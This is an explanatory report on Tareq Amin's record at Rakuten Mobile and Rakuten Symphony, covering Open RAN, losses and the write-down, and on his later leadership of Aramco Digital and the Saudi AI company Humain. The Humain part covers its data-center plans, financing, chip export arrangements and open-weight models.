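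Nobody involved has given a reason for Amin's departure other than the personal one. He left a few days before the next set of results, when the break-even target had been abandoned and the brownfield deals had still not materialised. That timing could suggest a link to the losses, but neither Hoare nor Lee said that Amin lost his job because of them, and Hoare was writing about Rakuten's finances months before he left.

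### Rakuten Mobile since 2023

Rakuten Mobile has grown steadily since he left. It had 10.01 million subscriptions at the end of 2025 and 11.05 million at the end of September 2026. These totals include customers served over other operators' networks, so they slightly exaggerate the growth since 2023. The company is still small compared with NTT Docomo, which had 90 million customers at the end of 2023.

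Rakuten's mobile business made its first full-year profit in 2025 as measured by EBITDA, which excludes depreciation, interest and tax. Rakuten Group (2026) reported EBITDA of 12.9 billion yen and an operating loss of 166.0 billion yen. Most of the difference is depreciation, which is a real cost for a company that has just built a national network. Any savings on construction would appear over the years as lower depreciation, so EBITDA cannot show whether Amin's cheaper network has paid for itself, and on the operating measure it has not.

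The operating loss has shrunk, though, from about 8,600 yen a month per customer in 2022 to about 1,400 in 2025, based on year-end subscriptions. In the third quarter of 2026, Rakuten Mobile had an operating loss of 30.3 billion yen and EBITDA of 8.7 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Rakuten Mobile narrows quarterly losses as subscribers exceed 11 million*. In the first quarter, it had an operating loss of 36.4 billion yen and EBITDA of 1.0 billion, so the statement in Sriwastawa's *Beyond the Network* (2026) that the mobile division had become profitable that quarter is correct only for EBITDA.

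The parent company has survived, but with large losses. It lost money in 2025 for the seventh year in a row, according to Jiji Press's *Rakuten Group Posts Net Loss of 177.8 B. Yen* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it made its first quarterly net profit in six years, 7.7 billion yen, according to TelecomTV's *Rakuten Group Q2 FY2026 financial results highlights*.

Coverage remains a weakness. Amin was determined to cover all of Japan with Rakuten's own network, but in 2023 the company signed a new roaming agreement with KDDI, and it has needed a partner ever since. Subscriber growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 because customers worried that roaming was shrinking, according to ケータイ Watch's *楽天モバイル、契約数1105万回線を突破* (2026). Mikitani replied that roaming would generally continue in the areas that still had it, according to ケータイ Watch's *楽天三木谷氏、ローミング縮小の「影響は限定的」* (2026). Rakuten Mobile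 planned to spend more than 200 billion yen on its network in 2026, partly to improve quality.

Rakuten Mobile is adding high-capacity 5G radios from the supplier 1Finity rather than going back to conventional equipment. The radios connect to Symphony's software through the O-RAN Alliance's open interface, so the network is now more open in the strict sense than the one Amin launched in 2020.

### Symphony and the market for Open RAN

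Symphony made its first full-year operating profit in 2025, on a non-GAAP basis, which generally leaves out one-off charges. Rakuten attributed the profit to larger sales to key customers and to its operations software. For the same year, it wrote down the value of Symphony's Open RAN business by 20.5 billion yen. Rakuten Group explained in its *Notice of Impairment Losses and Valuation Gains on Derivatives* (2026) that the Open RAN market had grown more slowly than expected and the business was taking longer to get started.

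Symphony says it has 74 customers, but that total includes buyers of cloud software, operations software and internet services as well as Open RAN software. Some of its recent Open RAN work with established operators is still at the testing stage. In Ukraine, Rakuten Symphony is running demonstration tests with Kyivstar, the country's largest operator, and has a Japanese grant for an Open RAN project there. In Bolivia, the operator Viva has agreed to evaluate Symphony's products, according to Telecompaper's *Viva Bolivia turns to Rakuten Symphony for open RAN collaboration*. Symphony is still pursuing its radio business and hired a new head for it in July 2026.

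Other companies have also found the market difficult. Mavenir, one of the best-known suppliers of Open RAN software, has withdrawn from it, according to Lam (2025), in *Mavenir is evolving its strategy to focus on AI-native solutions*. Dish's network was the main American example of a new national Open RAN network until 2025, when its parent, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX and to serve its mobile customers largely through AT&T's network. EchoStar was under financial and regulatory pressure, so the sale does not show that the technology failed.

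Sriwastawa estimates that radio networks that mix suppliers make up less than 5% of the industry worldwide. He has an interest in describing a market with room to grow, but the low figure also reflects poorly on his company, which has spent five years selling such networks. The figure excludes operators that buy equipment with open interfaces but take nearly all of it from one supplier. AT&T, for example, describes its Ericsson upgrade as Open RAN. These operators gain the option of changing suppliers later, but not the mix of smaller companies that Amin wanted.

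### What he can take credit for

Amin was right about the engineering, as Rakuten Mobile has run a national network on his design for more than six years. The losses don't disprove his claim that each site was about 40% cheaper to build, since a cheap network with too few customers will still lose money. He was wrong about how soon the savings would lead to a profit and how readily established operators would follow. Symphony's technology runs only two national networks from end to end, Rakuten's and 1&1's, and both belong to greenfield operators, which built their networks from scratch.

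Of the results since 2023, the continued use of Amin's design is the easiest to credit to him. He also deserves much of the credit for 1&1's launch, since he won the contract and led Symphony through most of the construction, though his successors finished the job. He contributed less to Rakuten Mobile's growth. The service plan for businesses, which has brought in many of the new subscribers, began in January 2023 while he was running the company, but his successors did most of the selling and cut the costs. They also deserve most of the credit for Symphony's profit, although it depends on the kind of operations software he had promoted since his time in India. He bears some responsibility for the 20.5 billion yen write-down, because he set Symphony's strategy and guided its acquisitions when Rakuten expected the market to grow much faster.

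## How did he come to lead Aramco Digital and then Humain, and what has he done there?

In October 2023, ten weeks after he left Rakuten, Amin announced on X that his "next mission" would be in Saudi Arabia. He wrote about helping the kingdom's "digital revolution" but did not name an employer, according to Fierce Network's *Ex-Rakuten boss Tareq Amin fetches up in Saudi*. He became chief executive of Aramco Digital, the state oil company's technology subsidiary. Some accounts date the appointment to 2024, perhaps because his announcement did not mention Aramco.

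Amin's official appointment at Humain came in May 2025, but the December 2024 start date in his career profile may be right. He helped to launch the company, according to *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026), so he had probably been working on it for some time before the public heard of it. He was still chief executive on October 22, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

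### Aramco Digital

Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* says that Aramco formed Aramco Digital in 2023 to meet the growing need for AI at Aramco and Saudi public bodies. Amin's best-known project there was a partnership with Groq, an American company that designs chips for inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. Aramco Digital committed to building the world's largest inference cluster on Groq's chips. A data center with 19,000 of them went online in early 2025, and that February Aramco announced another $1.5 billion to expand it.

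Aramco Digital's data centers in Dammam also began running DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, in February 2025. Aramco uses it to increase production and predict the condition of equipment, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform*. If Amin left Aramco Digital in December 2024, the date given in his profile, both systems started running after his departure, though he was responsible for the Groq deal.

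The Groq data center became part of Humain's business well before Aramco became a shareholder. In August 2025, Amin told Semafor that Humain and Groq hosted it together and that it had users in more than 130 countries. That October, PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding outline agreement to bring Aramco's AI assets and staff into Humain, and they closed the deal in November 2026. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash as well as "AI, compute, and digital assets," according to the press release in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). PIF and Aramco did not list the assets or say how many people would move.

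Humain also took over the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, another PIF business, and ALLaM, an Arabic language model. Amin therefore had more to start with than he did at Jio or Rakuten Mobile. He now describes ALLaM as a model "we created", but the government's data and AI authority originally developed it.

### What the chief executive decides

Humain calls itself a full-stack AI company, meaning it sells data centers, cloud computing, AI models and finished applications together. Its chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

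Day to day, Amin negotiates with suppliers and customers, chooses investments and sets the pace of construction. The state provides most of what makes the plan possible. Martin (2026) reports in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* that the energy ministry has committed 16 gigawatts of power to Humain, and that the Saudi and American governments agreed the AI partnership under which it gets its chips. Amin accompanied the crown prince to Washington for that agreement.

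Amin defers to his chairman on how fast to build data centers. Asked about raising the target, he said he was matching construction to customers' contracts, then added: "If I get asked by His Royal Highness to accelerate, I will absolutely accelerate." The chairman's request would be enough for him to build ahead of demand, a step most chief executives would have to persuade their shareholders to accept.

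TIME put Amin on its 2025 TIME100 AI list. Humain was only months old, so he must have been chosen more for its plans and money than for anything it had built.

### What is running

Besides the Groq hub, Humain has a cloud service that uses Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. It launched the service at the LEAP conference in Riyadh around the beginning of September 2026. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses the service to speed up government services and check that businesses follow the rules, according to Middle East AI News. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain has deployed several facilities with equipment from suppliers including Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm.

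This cloud is still small. Humain plans to expand it to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, a figure that refers to the electrical power available to its computers, the industry's measure of data center size. In August 2025, the company had expected to open data centers in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). The two figures may not cover the same sites, but Middle East AI News also calls current capacity "a far cry" from the company's targets.

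Humain's products include the chatbot Humain Chat, a line of Horizon computers, and Humain One, which the company describes as an operating system for AI agents. Since November 2025 it has offered Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to government bodies and businesses through Humain One.

### What Humain has signed or planned

Humain has announced far more than it has built. In May 2025 Nvidia described a plan for up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. According to Fortune (2025), by that November Humain had also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data center for xAI and, in a deal with Amazon, to install 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. Qualcomm's equipment was to account for 200 megawatts in 2026, and a joint venture with AMD and Cisco aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

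Adding these numbers together would exaggerate the total, because agreements with chip suppliers, customers and builders can all cover the same data center. The xAI data center, for example, will use Nvidia chips.

The construction contracts and delivery dates better indicate what Humain will have in the next year or two. The table combines details of the Nvidia expansion from EconoTimes with construction reports from MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal*, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

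| Project | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia expansion, first phase | 14 MW | Installation planned to begin in the fourth quarter |
| Nvidia expansion, second phase | 70 MW | Planned for 2027, subject to final agreements |
| Data centers by the Saudi contractor MIS | 250 MW, up from 50 MW | Original project continuing; the other 200 MW to follow in phases |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast | First 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW | Construction begun |
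| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October |

In October 2026, Humain announced an 84-megawatt expansion of its Nvidia deal, or about 27,000 chips. The first phase uses about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra chips and the second about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin generation. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts would go to an unnamed American customer. Another 20 megawatts are for Humain's own cloud, with a target date of July or August 2027.

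Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts were in addition to its earlier targets. Excluding the American customer's share leaves 34 megawatts, almost exactly what Humain had already planned for its cloud by mid-2027, so that part may just be the existing plan in more detail.

Humain's long-term targets are much larger and have changed. In September 2026 the company was still working toward 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Amin was already speaking of "a build towards 3 gigawatts", and in November PIF and Aramco gave 2030 as the date for those 3 gigawatts without explaining the increase from 1.9. To meet that target, Humain would have to open roughly 750 megawatts a year from 2027 to 2030. All the data centers in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

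### Has he found the customers?

Amin told Martin in September 2026, "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed." He had said much the same to Semafor a year earlier about existing data centers and those under construction. The claim is believable for those sites, since Middle East AI News also found that each of Humain's clusters had opened with large customer agreements in place. It doesn't cover the much larger capacity Humain hasn't started building.

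Some of the agreements for that later capacity are tentative. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has only a preliminary framework agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, half of the first stage, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Humain has also agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for the Canadian AI company Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*.

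Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) raised a related doubt about two loans that Humain signed in November 2026 with the state's National Infrastructure Fund. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips using about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could supply 1 gigawatt. Nexithon argues that the Nebius agreement does not prove that Humain will find buyers for the remaining 950 megawatts on schedule. Financing the grid first is sensible because power connections take a long time to build, but Humain will have to pay for them even if customers come late.

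Amin answers such doubts by saying that he builds at the pace of his contracts. He said lenders first ask who will buy the capacity, and he described his agreements with large technology companies as "bankable". He said he was not worried about land or grid capacity.

The war between the United States and Iran has given customers another reason to hesitate. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon had to move customers' work to other regions. Amin says Humain has spread its data centers across Saudi Arabia and is strengthening them, using what Aramco learned from protecting oil facilities. He also says demand has not slowed and computing in Humain's data centers costs customers about 30% less than elsewhere. That discount could outweigh a moderate risk for a company that can move its work quickly,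 but probably not for one that can't tolerate an interruption.

### Paying for it

Amin says a data center usually costs $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, 3 gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion. His figure seems to cover the buildings, power and cooling but not the chips, since MEED estimates the Al-Saad construction contract at $1 billion for 100 megawatts, or $10 million per megawatt. Infra's loan for chips works out to as much as $11.7 million per megawatt, so chips could easily double the cost. Humain doesn't pay for chips when it builds for the largest cloud companies, which buy their own, but it does when it sells computing from its own cloud.

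His goal is for shareholders to provide 30% of the money and outsiders 70%. For the buildings alone, that would mean about $10 billion to $11 billion from PIF and Aramco and $23 billion to $25 billion from outsiders. Aramco's $2.6 billion goes toward the shareholders' portion. Toward the outsiders' portion, the American investment company Blackstone has committed about $3 billion through its subsidiary AirTrunk, and Bloomberg reported plans for a $2.5 billion data center fund. The Infra loans come from another arm of the Saudi state, so they are weak evidence that outside lenders trust the business. Amin said in September that he was "getting close" to the 30–70 split, which may be true of the money raised so far but can't yet be true of the whole plan.

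Humain has to look abroad partly because PIF has told its companies to rely less on the fund. Amin also wants to list Humain's shares in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. In September 2026 he was assembling a team to prepare the listing, but Humain had not announced a definite timetable or size, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would bring in permanent capital and make borrowing cheaper, but that the sequence was difficult because Humain would still be under construction in 2029, "with most of its capex still ahead of it". Investors would have to value buildings that did not exist yet. Amin's policy of signing customers first reduces that problem, because investors can at least value the contracts.

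Humain also invests in other companies. It put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026, before SpaceX absorbed xAI and went public, and Amin calls the investment "a home run". PIF later disclosed a $26 billion stake in SpaceX, but that figure is PIF's and doesn't show what Humain earned. Amin first described a $10 billion venture fund in May 2025, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s AI company HUMAIN plans $10B venture fund* (2025). In September 2026 he said it would launch by the end of the year and might be larger. The fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or bring staff to the kingdom, so it also helps Humain find customers. That makes Humain's sales figures harder to interpret, because some customers may be spending money that Humain invested in them.

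### The chips and Washington

The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, and Amin has spent much of his time at Humain reassuring American officials. In October 2025 he said that he had given them detailed guarantees, including that Humain would not buy equipment from Huawei, his former employer. "I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The American and Saudi governments announced their AI partnership during the crown prince's visit to Washington later that year. Amin says the partnership gives Humain all the chips it needs, and in September 2026 he said he saw no "obstacles or issues".

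Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates was less certain. He pointed out to Hancock that Saudi Arabia lacked the export status the United States had recently given the United Arab Emirates. That status lets the Emirati company G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027. He thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. Amin may well be right that he can get the chips today, but the exact terms of the Saudi agreement are not public and a future administration could change them.

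Under the agreement, Humain cannot let Chinese companies train their most advanced models on its computers. It may run Chinese models that are already trained, and Amin says the Americans accept this.

### Models, data and safety

Amin is modest about Humain's ability to build leading models itself. He told Martin that ALLaM had used about 4,000 chips, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands, and that no company in the Middle East had yet built a state-of-the-art model. For now he wants Humain to be "a Switzerland for open models", offering open-weight models from several countries. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers.

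Humain built one of them, humain-m3, by adapting a model from the Chinese company MiniMax and training it on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic. According to Middle East AI News, it had the highest average score of the models tested on seven Arabic benchmarks. It is available as a research preview. Humain is also working with the American company Reflection AI and France's Mistral.

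Amin argues for open models because they give Humain more control. After the United States temporarily cut off access to some models, he said that open weights gave him an answer "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". Humain can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the foreign company that made it withdraws its online service. Mistral similarly promises customers that they can keep their data within boundaries they set and choose the country where the models run. But Humain is less independent in hardware than in software, because it still needs American permission to buy the chips that run the models.

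The risks Amin discussed in his September 2026 interviews were mostly losing access to technology, running short of power, and attacks on data centers. Neither published interview dealt with people misusing AI or with models behaving dangerously. Humain does plan to finish safety training on humain-m3 before releasing the weights, which is the right order because it could not recall them afterward.

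In November 2026 Humain promised that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. It also said that it would own its whole stack, built and operated in the kingdom, and that Humain+, a learning platform, would follow in 2027 (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). "Available" does not necessarily mean that Humain trained the model, which may well come from a partner, given what Amin had said two months earlier about the shortage of chips and researchers.

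### What he brought from telecom

Amin still wants to control the whole system. At LEAP he went through data centers, chips, models and developer tools, and said Humain was "building that intelligence in Saudi Arabia", according to Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships* (2026). He also still talks about unit costs, as he has since his lesson about components in India. He used automation at Rakuten to run a network with few staff, and at Humain he also sells it to other companies through Humain One.

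But the savings come from different sources. In Japan, Amin saved money by putting less equipment at each site. Humain sells computing power, so using fewer chips would leave it with less to sell. Amin attributes its low costs mainly to cheap energy and plentiful land, which were already available. He also has less influence over his main supplier. Rakuten persuaded Nokia to open its radios to another company's software, but Humain buys Nvidia's chips and systems largely as Nvidia designs them. AMD, Qualcomm and Groq give him alternatives, though the October expansion still went to Nvidia.

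Humain also depends on a few large companies that can rent computers in many countries, while a mobile operator sells to millions of people who live where its network is and can easily absorb the loss of any one of them. But Humain can put up one building at a time and wait for a customer to sign before starting the next, whereas Rakuten had to cover much of Japan before it could compete. That should make large losses like Rakuten Mobile's easier to avoid, provided the crown prince doesn't ask Amin to build faster.
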